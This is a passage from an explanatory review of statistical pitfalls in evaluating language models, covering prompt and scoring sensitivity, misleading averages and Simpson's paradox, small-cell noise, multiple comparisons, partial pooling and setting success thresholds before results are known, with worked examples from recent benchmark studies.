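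Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect, so the result mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. But some of the influential votes looked like mistakes, such as a user choosing the clearly worse answer. A platform could justify a rule that screens out careless votes, but it could also choose the winner by writing that rule after seeing the ranking.

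Developers also have some control over these rankings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), a single-author preprint, cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of its Llama 4 model on the voting platform Chatbot Arena and published only the highest score, an example of the best-of-several problem.

### Is the model inconsistent, or the scoring?

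A model might give the right answer under every prompt and still lose marks because the scoring method doesn't recognize it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways. One was the usual automatic method, which compares probabilities or looks for an exact format. For the other, they gave a second model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked whether the response matched.

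On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of Google's Gemma 2 under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a point. Hua and colleagues also measured how well the ranking of four open models under one template matched the ranking under another, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rose from 0.30 with the usual method to 0.92 with the model judge.

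Carefully built automatic scoring can also work well. For a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a script that recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with a judge (0.96 for both).

But better scoring did not remove all of the instability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the average match between the rankings of the same four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark Gemma 2's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 templates. Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 52% of them. On the rest, whether its answer was correct depended on the template, and the scoring method cannot explain those differences.

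Habba, Arviv and colleagues also found in *DOVE* that accuracy varies widely with how a question is presented, even under more flexible scoring. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and made more than 6,500 versions of each by varying the wording, the labels and order of the options, the separators between them and the number of examples. They counted the option closest in meaning to a model's response as its answer. Rewording the instructions alone changed Mistral's accuracy by 8%. Adding worked examples reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

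Their most extreme result was for a model called OLMo, whose accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 1% to 99%. The order of the options probably explains more of this range than the wording does. One of the orders puts the correct answer first every time, so a model that tends to choose the first option would do very well with that order and very badly with others. This tendency is a real fault in the model, but few evaluators would use such an order.

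Li and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. Changing only the scoring method moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 47 points, and when they scored by probability alone, the three models ranked in the same order in all 12 configurations. Much of the instability on that benchmark therefore came from the freedom to choose a scoring method. But when they scored only written replies, one pair of models still had a flip rate of 0.361 (13 of 36). Unreadable replies don't explain this, because the headline rate on TruthfulQA was the same after the screen for readable replies. They didn't include a model as judge in the grid, so nobody knows how many of the reversals would remain under Hua and colleagues' method.

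### Noise and design sensitivity

Drawing more questions reduces the uncertainty in a model's score that comes from the chance of drawing easy ones. But if another template would have given a different result, more questions only make the estimate for the chosen template more precise.

Messing separates these two sources of error. Leaving out the ways in which they interact, the variance of a score is roughly:

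(item variance) / N + (template variance) / V

N is the number of items, and V is the number of templates the evaluator averages over. Only the first part shrinks as N grows.

The model from the earlier examples gets 70% right on average across all reasonable templates. If its true score varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, an evaluator who uses one template and accounts only for random variation from the choice of items will report a 95% confidence interval that is too narrow, and adding items will make this worse.

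| Items | Templates | Standard error from items alone | Full standard error | How often the reported 95% interval contains 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.65 points | 4.0 points | 81% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.84 points | 3.1 points | 40% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 0.26 points | 3.0 points | 14% |
| 300 | 9 | 2.65 points | 2.8 points | 93% |

Using nine templates on 300 items takes 2,700 answers and gives a better estimate than using one template on 30,000 items.

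Messing found the same problem in real evaluations. Intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so 49% of the time when models rated the ideology of texts, and 80% of the time for judgments of whether a response was safe. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the usual intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been.

Averaging over templates makes sense if they are interchangeable ways of asking the same thing, but averaging makes less sense for choices that change what the evaluator is measuring. For example, the average of a score from written replies and a score from probabilities doesn't describe anything a user would encounter. Messing treats temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the choice of model as fixed decisions of this kind, and recommends showing how the result changes with each one, which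 in practice means publishing the cells.

### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues ran their small models in a compressed form that fits on a consumer graphics card. The compression probably isn't the main cause of the reversals, because the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons when they repeated a small part of the grid at higher precision. Model size may matter more. They tested this on four configurations with larger versions of two of the models, Qwen (32 billion parameters) and Yi (34 billion).

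The effect of model size depended on the benchmark. As size increased, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores shrank from 35 points to 7 on XSTest and from 22 to 4 on ToxiGen, but grew from 49 to 63 on TruthfulQA. Yi followed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Two models and four configurations are too few to establish a trend, but these results are evidence against the idea that sensitivity to the evaluator's choices simply disappears as models get bigger.

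Prompt wording seems to matter less for newer models on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open reasoning model, and the model's average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so the standard error of a single run is about 3 points, and chance could account for this range.

Messing tested responses from four models released in late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on a safety benchmark. Three other models judged whether each response was safe, using five versions of the instructions. The wording of the instructions explained 4% of the variation in verdicts. Disagreement between judges over particular responses explained 44%, and 61% in a separate check that used three leading models from 2026 as judges. A single model wrote all the rewordings, so Messing considers the figure for wording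 a lower bound.

This is compatible with the results of Hua and colleagues, who got almost identical scores from two different judges, because their judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. There is often no agreed answer about whether a response is safe, so even a stronger judge has nothing to check against.

Li and colleagues' flip rates shouldn't be used to infer whether verdicts on frontier models flip more or less often, because the study tested no closed models or agents and ran its larger models on only a small part of the grid. For frontier models, the choices most worth varying are probably the scaffold and the judge, which the grid did not include.

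## What does an average hide, and when is a single cell too small to read?

Even when evaluators agree on a configuration, they still have to combine the cells into an overall score, and the method they use can change which model ranks first. A model can even beat its rival in every cell and still have the lower average.

### Winning every cell and losing overall

Suppose an evaluator scores two models on a mixture of easy and hard items.

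| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| Model B | 320 of 400 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |

Model A scores 10 points higher than Model B on both easy and hard items, but Model B's overall score is 26 points higher because 80% of its items were easy, compared with 20% of Model A's. If Model B had matched Model A on each kind of item, its overall score would have been 78%, which is 36 points above Model A's, solely because a larger share of its items were easy.

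Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can't happen if the evaluator scores both models on all the same items and weights the items in the same way. If a share w of the weight goes to the easy items, Model A's overall lead is:

w × 10 + (1 − w) × 10 = 10 points

The overall lead is always a weighted average of the leads in the cells, so it can't be negative if they are all positive.

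Evaluators can unintentionally score two models on different items by leaving out failed runs. Suppose both models get the same 400 easy and 400 hard items. Model A finishes all of them, while Model B times out on 300 of the hard ones.

| | Items given | Timed out | Correct | Score on finished items | Score with timeouts as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy | 400 | 0 | 360 | 90% | 90% |
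| Model A, hard | 400 | 0 | 120 | 30% | 30% |
| Model A, all | 800 | 0 | 480 | 60% | 60% |
| Model B, easy | 400 | 0 | 320 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B, hard | 400 | 300 | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Model B, all | 800 | 300 | 340 | 68% | 42.5% |

If the evaluator drops the timeouts, Model B wins by 8 points because it failed to finish most of the hard items. Even its 20% is probably too high, since the hard items it finished were probably the easier ones.

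In *VABench*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when testing models that control simulated robot arms. They counted running out of allowed actions as a failure and excluded nothing, so they scored every model on the same 280 scenes. That rule makes less sense if the evaluator's own server crashes, because the crash isn't evidence of how well the model performs. The evaluator could then rerun the item or drop it for both models, so that both are still scored on the same items.

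### An exception for detectors

Using the same items prevents a reversal only if the overall score is an average of item scores. Researchers often judge detectors, including probes, by AUROC, which is not an average of this kind. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. When researchers pool several tasks, the two cases can come from different tasks.

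Suppose a detector is meant to give higher scores to a model's wrong answers than to its right ones. On one task, it scores every wrong answer 2 and every right answer 1. On another, it scores them 6 and 5. Its AUROC is 100% on each task. But if the researchers pool equal numbers of all four kinds of answer, the detector ranks wrong answers from the first task below right answers from the second. A quarter of all pairs of wrong and right answers are then in the wrong order, so its AUROC falls to 75%. A second detector that orders 80% of pairs correctly, whichever tasks they come from, would have a higher pooled AUROC despite doing worse on each task.

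Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from a language model. They compared 35 methods for spotting wrong answers across four question sets. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four sets in 239 pairs, and for 66 of these pairs they found a mix of the four sets that would reverse the order.

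They searched for the mixes most likely to cause a reversal, so ordinary benchmarks probably reverse less often than 66 in 239. Many of the reversals also depended on how they marked the answers. Of 62 they found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three marking methods. When they rescaled each method's scores to have similar distributions on every question set, all 66 reversals disappeared. A researcher who pools a probe's scores across tasks should therefore check whether the scores are on the same scale.

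### When each model wins some cells

More often, each model wins some cells, and their order by average depends on each cell's weight. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by subject and found that 29.5% of pairs of open-weight models reversed order between science and "art and sports". Some of these pairs may have been nearly tied and swapped by chance.

*scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show how the weights matter. The researchers, who work for the company LatchBio, tested eight models on 394 problems in analysing gene activity in individual biological cells, using data from six laboratory platforms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 45.2% right overall and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 44.2%. GPT-5.2 led by 54.5% to 41.2% on data from the Illumina platform, but Sonnet led by 34.2% to 23.0% on data from MissionBio.

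If a laboratory uses only those two platforms and does a share w of its work on Illumina, the models have equal average scores when 13.3 × w = 11.2 × (1 − w), so w is about 46%. GPT-5.2 is the better choice above that share, and Sonnet is better below it. GPT-5.2 leads across the benchmark's 85 Illumina and 81 MissionBio problems, but a laboratory has no reason to use those proportions.

### The case for publishing more detail

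In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that researchers should break down their results instead of relying on averages. One of their examples was a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Another was an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had caught. A hospital would want to know that before deciding whether to replace a radiologist with the system or use both together.

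Burnell and colleagues also pointed out that using a simple average is a judgment about how important each task is. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, a task about understanding sports counted as much toward the overall score as one about causal reasoning. They recommended that researchers explain such choices, report results by the features likely to affect performance, and publish the result for every item. This was rare at the time, and they cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results.

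Averages can also hide the side effects of changing a model. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether making a language model fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. Analysing all contexts together showed no such effect, but separating them showed significant harm in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, but even without a reversal, an average can hide any harm that affects only some of the cells.

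*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should by default publish every item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score in a standard format. Evaluators already produce this data when they run a benchmark, but they routinely discard it after computing the average. To show that such releases are practical, Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

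Jiang and colleagues used the archive to find problems that a table of cells could miss. One benchmark task, from a set called bAbI, tests simple deduction with puzzles about which animals fear which. They grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. All the "sheep" items were in one group, nearly all the "wolf" items in another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items in a third. A model's score therefore seems to depend on which animals it tends to name as well as on whether it can reason.

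One objection is that published items are more likely to end up in a model's training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out items more easily when they know which items to look for, and that evaluators could hold some items back or delay their release. Filtering only helps if developers do it, so holding items back seems safer for high-stakes tests. Another objection is the extra work. Evaluators wouldn't have to rerun the models, but they would have to convert and check the files, and someone would have to maintain the archive.

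### What a complete table needs

For each cell, readers need the score, the number of items or runs behind it and a measure of uncertainty. They also need to know how many runs the researchers excluded and why. If the researchers didn't report exclusions, a reader of the timeout example would see only that Model B got 68% and Model A got 60%.

Researchers should also show empty cells and give the reason for each one. A cell may be empty because the task doesn't apply, the model crashed or the researchers ran out of money, and a reader would draw different conclusions from each. Workman and colleagues list the number of problems for every combination of platform and type of task. Their benchmark includes no quality-control problems for the ParseBio platform, and they explain that its standard workflow has no explicit quality-filtering step. Cells that no model passes belong in the table too,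 because leaving them out makes the benchmark look easier than it is.

The counts also warn readers about cells that are too small to interpret. Workman and colleagues' filled cells contain between 1 and 34 problems.

### Twenty items, sixty cells

If a model gets half the items in a cell right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy extends on either side by about:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

If a model scores 50% on 20 items, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Halving that margin takes four times as many items, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 items in total.

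Workman and colleagues read too much into one small difference. They write that MissionBio "inverts rankings" because xAI's Grok-4, seventh of the eight models overall, beat GPT-5.2, which was third. The scores were 24.7% and 23.0%, a gap equivalent to fewer than two of the 81 problems, and the 95% intervals overlap (about 18% to 32% for Grok-4 and 15% to 31% for GPT-5.2). Sonnet's 11-point lead over GPT-5.2 on the same platform is better evidence that the ranking changes, though those intervals also overlap.

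Small cells can also make a stable ranking look unstable. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, compared its overall ranking of models with the ranking in each subgroup of simulated users. The rankings barely changed, and the paper attributed the lower correlations to small cells rather than to real differences between subgroups.

Testing every cell in a large table can also produce false alarms. If researchers test 60 cells at the 5% level and none has a real effect, they will get three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, they have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

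Suppose a model guesses every answer in 60 cells, each with 20 two-option questions. On average, its best cell will score about 75% and its worst about 25%. A researcher could publish the whole table and still write an abstract about the model's surprising strength in one area and weakness in another. Many readers would read only the abstract and never see the other 58 cells.

Burnell and colleagues warned that splitting data into smaller pieces can produce findings that are only artefacts of the data. They recommended using large and varied sets of items, correcting for multiple comparisons and naming the important features in advance where possible.

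### Publishing cells without comparing them

In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published every cell but declined to compare models within individual tasks. They had four inexpensive models complete ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, as human participants do online. Each model completed each experiment ten times, for a total of 40 cells and 400 sessions. They scored each session from 0 to 100 on whether the model finished, how accurate it was and whether its data showed patterns typical of people.

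Results varied widely between sessions. On a gambling task, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged 63.2 with a standard deviation of 24.8. Fernandez and colleagues therefore make claims only about the models as a group and say that ten sessions are too few to compare two models on one task.

Discounting the largest gaps between models because their ranges overlap on most tasks seems too strict. Those ranges show how much single sessions vary, and the average of ten sessions is about three times as precise as a single session. On a set of moral dilemmas, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 94.9 with a standard deviation of 5.4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano averaged 53.6 with a standard deviation of 10.3. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only a few usable sessions. But four models and ten tasks allow up to 60 comparisons, so caution about the smaller gaps makes sense.

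Gemini ranked first overall in all 2,000 of the random resamplings that Fernandez and colleagues ran, but the order of the bottom two models depended on which sessions they counted. Over all sessions, GPT-5.4 nano scored 36.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 26.4. When they counted only sessions with enough data to test at least half of the human patterns (weighted by importance), Qwen3-VL led by 48.3 to 45.7. It had only 41 such sessions out of 100, against 63 for GPT-5.4 nano.

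The published cells show that this lead depended on the mix of tasks. Qwen3-VL had no usable sessions on three of the ten tasks. Both models had usable sessions on the other seven, and weighting those tasks equally puts GPT-5.4 nano ahead by 46.2 to 43.4. The individual cells are too noisy to show that either model is better, but readers could not have checked the task mix without them.

Fernandez and colleagues also list the models they left out and explain why. The service they used to run models had withdrawn one, and they dropped another to save money. They couldn't score two more because the browser software rejected the format of those models' commands.

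### Naming the main result in advance

Researchers can avoid building a paper around a lucky cell by naming one aggregate as the main result before they run the evaluation. They also need to specify the weights and how they will handle failed runs, since either can change how the models rank. They can still publish the other cells as exploratory results.

*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose the best model for each request, has 21 cells with 14 items each. One item is worth about 7 points in a cell, so the configuration, set beforehand, bases conclusions on the total across all cells. The paper also reports what the total score would be if the best model handled each cell, using that cell's 14 items both to choose the model and to score it. It notes that changing a single item could change some of those choices. The optimizer's curse in each of the 21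 cells also inflates this total.

An overall average is the wrong main result if the question is about a particular group. Someone deciding whether to use the face classifier on the public needs to know how it performs for darker-skinned women. The researchers should name that cell in advance and collect enough faces to measure it well. If they instead picked the lowest-scoring group after seeing the results, they would exaggerate the problem, because the lowest score is usually low partly by chance.

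### Correcting for many tests

Researchers who want to test every cell can divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 cells, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.08%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the whole table to at most 5%.

After correcting for many tests, researchers can detect only very large effects in small cells. With 20 two-option questions, a model needs 15 right answers to differ significantly from guessing in a single test, but 18 after correcting for 60 tests. If its true accuracy is 75%, its chance of reaching the threshold falls from 62% to 9%. Other, less strict corrections limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells. Under the most common one, if ten of the 60 cells have p-values below 0.8%, all ten count as significant.

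Fernandez and colleagues tested 39 human patterns without correcting for multiple comparisons, arguing that they specified each pattern beforehand and report it separately. They also ran a program that pressed random keys and scored it the same way. It averaged 0.18 out of 1 for human patterns, while the models averaged 0.49 in sessions with enough data. This comparison shows how much of the average score chance alone can produce, but a reader who picks out the most striking pattern still has to allow for the fact that 39 were tested.

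### Partial pooling

To avoid taking small cells at face value, researchers can shrink each cell's score towards the average of all the cells, just as evaluators can for models that pass a screen. Partial pooling does this, and it moves small cells further than large ones. The weight on the cell's own score is:

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the cells' true scores, σ is the standard deviation of results on single items, and n is the number of items in the cell. The rest of the weight goes to the overall average.

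Suppose the average across all cells is 50%, and a cell with 20 items scores 75%. When a model gets about half its items right, σ is about 50 points. If τ is 10 points, the weight is 100 / (100 + 2,500/20), or 0.44. The estimate is therefore 50 + 0.44 × 25, or about 61%. With 300 items, the weight would be 0.92 and the estimate 73%.

Researchers usually have to estimate τ from the table itself. If the cells vary no more than chance would predict, τ comes out near zero and every estimate ends up close to the average, so the model that guessed every answer no longer appears to have a special strength or weakness. But *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests that simple estimates of how much cells vary are stable only if most cells have at least 20 to 30 responses, and recommends partial pooling below that. This guideline is for measuring variation across a whole table. A single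 cell with 20 responses still has an interval of about 22 points either way.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that partial pooling is useful when tasks differ greatly in size because it steadies the estimates for the smallest ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had access to a language model with novices who had only the internet, on five laboratory tasks. The researchers fitted statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them, and used cross-validation to choose a pooled one for their estimates.

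Partial pooling assumes that the cells are similar enough for data from some to improve the estimates for others, which is risky if one cell is a real exception. Suppose the face classifier's 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women had come from a small cell, and the overall error rate was 10%. With a weight of 0.44 on the cell's own rate, partial pooling would have reduced the estimate to about 21%. Researchers who use it should therefore also publish the raw scores, and collect more data for any cell where a serious failure would matter.

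## How can a threshold be set before the results are known?

Researchers who name their main result in advance must also choose a threshold for success before they know what numbers to expect. They can decide what difference would matter in practice, run a pilot, simulate the results chance would produce, measure a reference model, or tune the threshold on other tasks. Any of these methods can produce a bad threshold, and some can still let the results influence it.

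### The smallest difference that matters

Developers often compress a language model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and then claim it works as well as the original. In the preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such claims from research papers, model documentation and vendor guides. None of them stated in advance how much accuracy a model could lose and still count as equivalent.

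Singh set this margin at 2 percentage points before the audit. Choosing any such margin requires a judgment about how people will use the model. Two extra errors per hundred answers may not matter in a chatbot, but they could in a tool that checks prescriptions. Researchers also have a reason to choose a wide margin, because halving it quadruples the number of items they need.

Researchers can also let the results determine the margin without realising it. Singh planned to use a margin of 2 points, and also a claim's own margin if it stated one. No claim did, but Singh at first treated the largest loss each source had reported as its margin. This raised the number of claims with too few test items from 1 of 12 to 5. Another correction changed the count to 4, which Singh published and then withdrew ten days later. With the 2-point margin used throughout, the count is 1 of 11. Singh had frozen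 the plan before any of this, but its wording was loose enough to allow a reading that gave a more striking result.

### Detecting a difference and showing that it matters

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Suppose the margin is 2 points and an evaluator gets one of these confidence intervals for a compressed model's loss of accuracy:

| Interval for the loss | Difference detected? | Loss of more than 2 points? |
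|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 points | yes | no |
| −1 to 1 points | no | no |
| −3 to 5 points | no | unclear |
| 0.5 to 4 points | yes | unclear |
| 3 to 6 points | yes | yes |

The evaluator detects a difference if the interval excludes zero, and can call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. Evaluators who use few items will often get an interval that meets neither condition, and many of them wrongly report that the models perform the same.

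Singh gives a formula for the number of items needed to show equivalence. If d is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is the margin, it is:

n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

The share d matters because the items a model newly gets wrong can cancel out those it newly gets right. Singh collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models still differed on individual items. With a typical disagreement of 12%, the formula gives 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points and 7,420 for a margin of 1 point.

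These figures seem too low. Singh wants an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when two models really are equal, but the formula allows for error in only one direction. The estimate can be too high or too low, so the real chance is about 60%. Replacing 2.49 with 2.93 gives the intended 80% and raises the number of items needed from 1,855 to about 2,570.

The correction affects the one claim that Singh flagged, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ. That paper tested 1,838 items. Singh had to estimate the disagreement from similar comparisons, which put the required number of items between 1,364 and 4,328, so whether the paper had tested enough depended on the estimate. With the corrected formula, the lowest requirement is about 1,890 items, more than the paper tested. The GPTQ claim could still be true, but the paper tested too few items to support it.

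Most of the public comparisons are also inconclusive. Among 1,398 comparisons of models from around 2023, 4.9% showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, and 69.2% showed neither. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because eight comparisons must have shown both equivalence and a detectable difference of less than 2 points.

### Pilots and simulations

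Researchers can use a pilot to estimate how much results vary, which helps them choose a threshold and a sample size. They should leave the pilot data out of the main analysis, because otherwise they would be using the same data to set the threshold and to test whether it is met. Singh looked at two comparisons before writing the plan, and excluded all 99 comparisons involving those two pairs of models from the headline figures.

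A small pilot can badly misestimate how often two models disagree. If the true rate is 12%, a pilot with 100 items could easily show anything from 6% to 18%, and the corrected formula would then require between 1,300 and 3,900 items. Researchers can plan for the upper end, but this won't help if the pilot items were easier than those in the full study.

Researchers can simulate the scores that chance alone would produce. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company Postman, tested whether agents can complete jobs by sending a series of requests to other programs. The study ran 19 models on 467 tasks, with five attempts at each. The share of tasks that a model passed on all five attempts ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%, a spread of 44 points. The researchers then simulated 19 equally reliable models 2,000 times and found that chance alone would produce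 a spread of about seven points.

A simulation that leaves out a source of noise underestimates the spread that chance could produce. This one treated the tasks as independent, but they come from only 13 simulated environments, and a model that struggles with one task in an environment may struggle with others there. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence raises the chance spread. If a model's results within an environment had a correlation of 0.1, the chance spread would be about 15 points instead of seven. That is still far below 44, but it would undermine a claim based on a spread of 10.

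The simulation also needed the models' average pass rate, which nobody knew until the run was over. Researchers can freeze the simulation code before the run and use it to calculate the threshold once the average is available. Freezing a procedure works as well as freezing a number, provided the procedure leaves the researchers nothing to decide.

### Reference runs

Researchers can also define success relative to a reference model. An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, did this for world models, which predict the results of possible actions so that a robot or program can plan. Noise in the images makes these models plan badly, but training on noisy images can help. For each of four simulated tasks, they trained one version of a model without added noise and eight versions with increasing amounts. They then counted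 a version as recovered if its success rate on noisy images was at least:

base + 0.8 × (best − base)

Here "base" is the success rate of the version trained without noise, and "best" is the highest rate among the nine. To count as recovered, a version also had to lose no more than 5 points on clean images.

An and colleagues fixed the 80% and 5-point figures in advance, but the pass mark still depends on the results. On a block-pushing task called PushT, the average base score was 7.2% and the average best score was 86.8%, so the pass mark, 80% of the way from base to best, is about 71%. On another task, Cube, it is about 61%. The best version always meets the requirement on noisy images, however poorly it performs. Because the best score is the highest of nine noisy scores, the optimizer's curse makes the pass mark slightly too high.

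A reference score, and any threshold based on it, is valid only for the configuration that produced the score. Singh found that changing how a script extracted answers from an uncompressed model's replies raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the replies were the same.

Singh's main experiment required the uncompressed models to pass separate checks. After one of these checks failed, Singh derived new ones and recorded them in a dated amendment before looking at any accuracy results from the experiment. Choosing new checks after seeing those results would have been much harder to defend.

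### Cut-offs chosen on other tasks

An and colleagues also wanted to identify recovered versions without running the planning tests. They measured how far noise shifts a version's predictions, relative to the version trained without noise, and how often the predictions for different situations remain distinguishable. They needed the second measure because a model that predicts the same thing for every situation is unaffected by noise but useless for planning.

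One study chose cut-offs for two measures on some of its four tasks and applied them unchanged to the rest. In 13 of the 14 possible splits, the procedure chose the same cut-offs: a relative shift of at most 0.3 and at least 95% of situations distinguishable. When two or three tasks were used to choose the cut-offs, the first version accepted was never more than one noise level away from the first that had recovered.

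The exception was choosing the cut-offs on Reacher alone, a robot-arm control task. The procedure set the limit on the shift at 0.1, which matched the start of recovery on Reacher exactly, though 0.3 also worked well there. On the other three tasks, the first recovered versions had shifts above 0.1, so the cut-off rejected them and detected recovery up to five noise levels too late. It identified only 54% of the recovered versions on those tasks.

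The procedure set the Reacher cut-off without using success rates from the other tasks, but the cut-off still failed on those tasks because Reacher was unlike them. Tuning on several tasks seems much safer, although the agreement between 13 splits is weaker evidence than it looks because they all reuse the same four tasks. The procedure also couldn't choose a limit above 0.3, so a looser limit might have worked better.

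### Yes, no, unclear and cannot be scored

When a result can only pass or fail, a tiny difference in score can reverse the verdict. In another test, An and colleagues used blurred and low-resolution images and required training on noise to improve success by at least 5 points. In two of 24 comparisons, success rose by 4 points, so their rule counted these as failures, though they describe them as boundary cases. Each score came from 300 attempts, so the standard error of a difference could be as much as 4 points, and the test could not reliably distinguish a gain of 4 from a gain of 5. If they had decided beforehand on a range of gains to count as unclear, these two cases would have fallen into it.

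The Gemma study described earlier used a confidence interval to decide when a result was inconclusive. Researchers can also define the unclear band by counting cells, as Singh did in an experiment on two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model, and Singh tested whether the random choice of sample could change which method did better. The experiment had eight cells, covering four models on two benchmarks, and Singh gave both methods the same five random samples in each cell.

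| Verdict | Frozen rule |
|---|---|
| Supported | The winner changes between samples in at least 3 of 8 cells, or a method's spread across samples is at least as large as the average gap between the methods in at least 4 |
| Disconfirmed | The winner changes in at most 1 cell, and the larger spread is less than half the gap in at least 6 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

The winner changed in five cells, and the spread was at least as large as the gap in seven, so Singh reported that the hypothesis was supported. The rule made support easier to reach than disconfirmation, because either of two conditions was enough for support, while disconfirmation required both. If two methods were equally good, the winner would change at least once in five samples about 94% of the time. The experiment therefore mostly shows that GPTQ and AWQ are often close to tied, which is still useful to someone who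 plans to compress a model once with each method and keep the better result.

Singh also decided in advance when to run more cells. Singh would run the four cells with smaller models first, and add the four with larger models only if the winner changed in at least one of the first four, or if the spread was at least as large as the gap in at least two. The winner changed in two cells and the spread was at least as large as the gap in three, so Singh ran the rest. A researcher without such a rule could stop when the results looked good and continue when they didn't, which is one of the freedoms that raised the false-positive rate in Simmons and colleagues' simulations.

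But the rule for running more cells was also lopsided. If the first four cells had shown no sign of an effect, Singh would have stopped and called the hypothesis undecided, because a verdict required all eight. So even the strongest early evidence against the hypothesis could not have disconfirmed it. Running all eight cells regardless would have avoided this, but could have required more runs.

Some results don't belong in any of the three categories. In the audit of published claims, Singh couldn't assess 5 of the 16. Four lacked necessary information, and one used a graded measure of image captions that the method couldn't handle. Counting these five as failures would give 6 failures out of 16, while dropping them without saying so would give 1 out of 11. Singh reports them separately and gives the reason for each, so readers can see how much of the evidence is missing.

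Wan and colleagues faced the same problem with a model whose provider's safety filter blocked 87.8% of its runs. The model passed 90.9% of the runs that the filter allowed. Counting the blocked runs as failures would have lowered its score to about 11%. They left the model out of the ranking and reported both percentages. A customer who must use the model through that filter may care more about the 11%.

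### Tasks that no model passes

If every model fails a task, the task may be very hard or broken. APIFlow-Bench has 226 tasks that combine up to 20 steps, and Wan and colleagues found 18 that none of the 19 models passed in a total of 95 attempts per task. A reference solution passes all 18, so they are solvable. But the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether this explains the failures or the tasks are beyond current models. Adding the missing steps to the instructions and running the models again would be a good test.

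One study kept 18 flagged tasks in its benchmark so that the benchmark would stay the same for everyone, and reported results with and without them. The overall pass rate on multi-step tasks was 77.0% with the flagged tasks and 83.7% without. On the 20-step tasks, removing them raised the best model's score from 72.7% to 88.9% and the worst model's from 43.6% to 53.3%. Removing tasks that every model fails multiplies every score by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking, but here it widened the gap between the best and worst models from 29 percentage points to 36.

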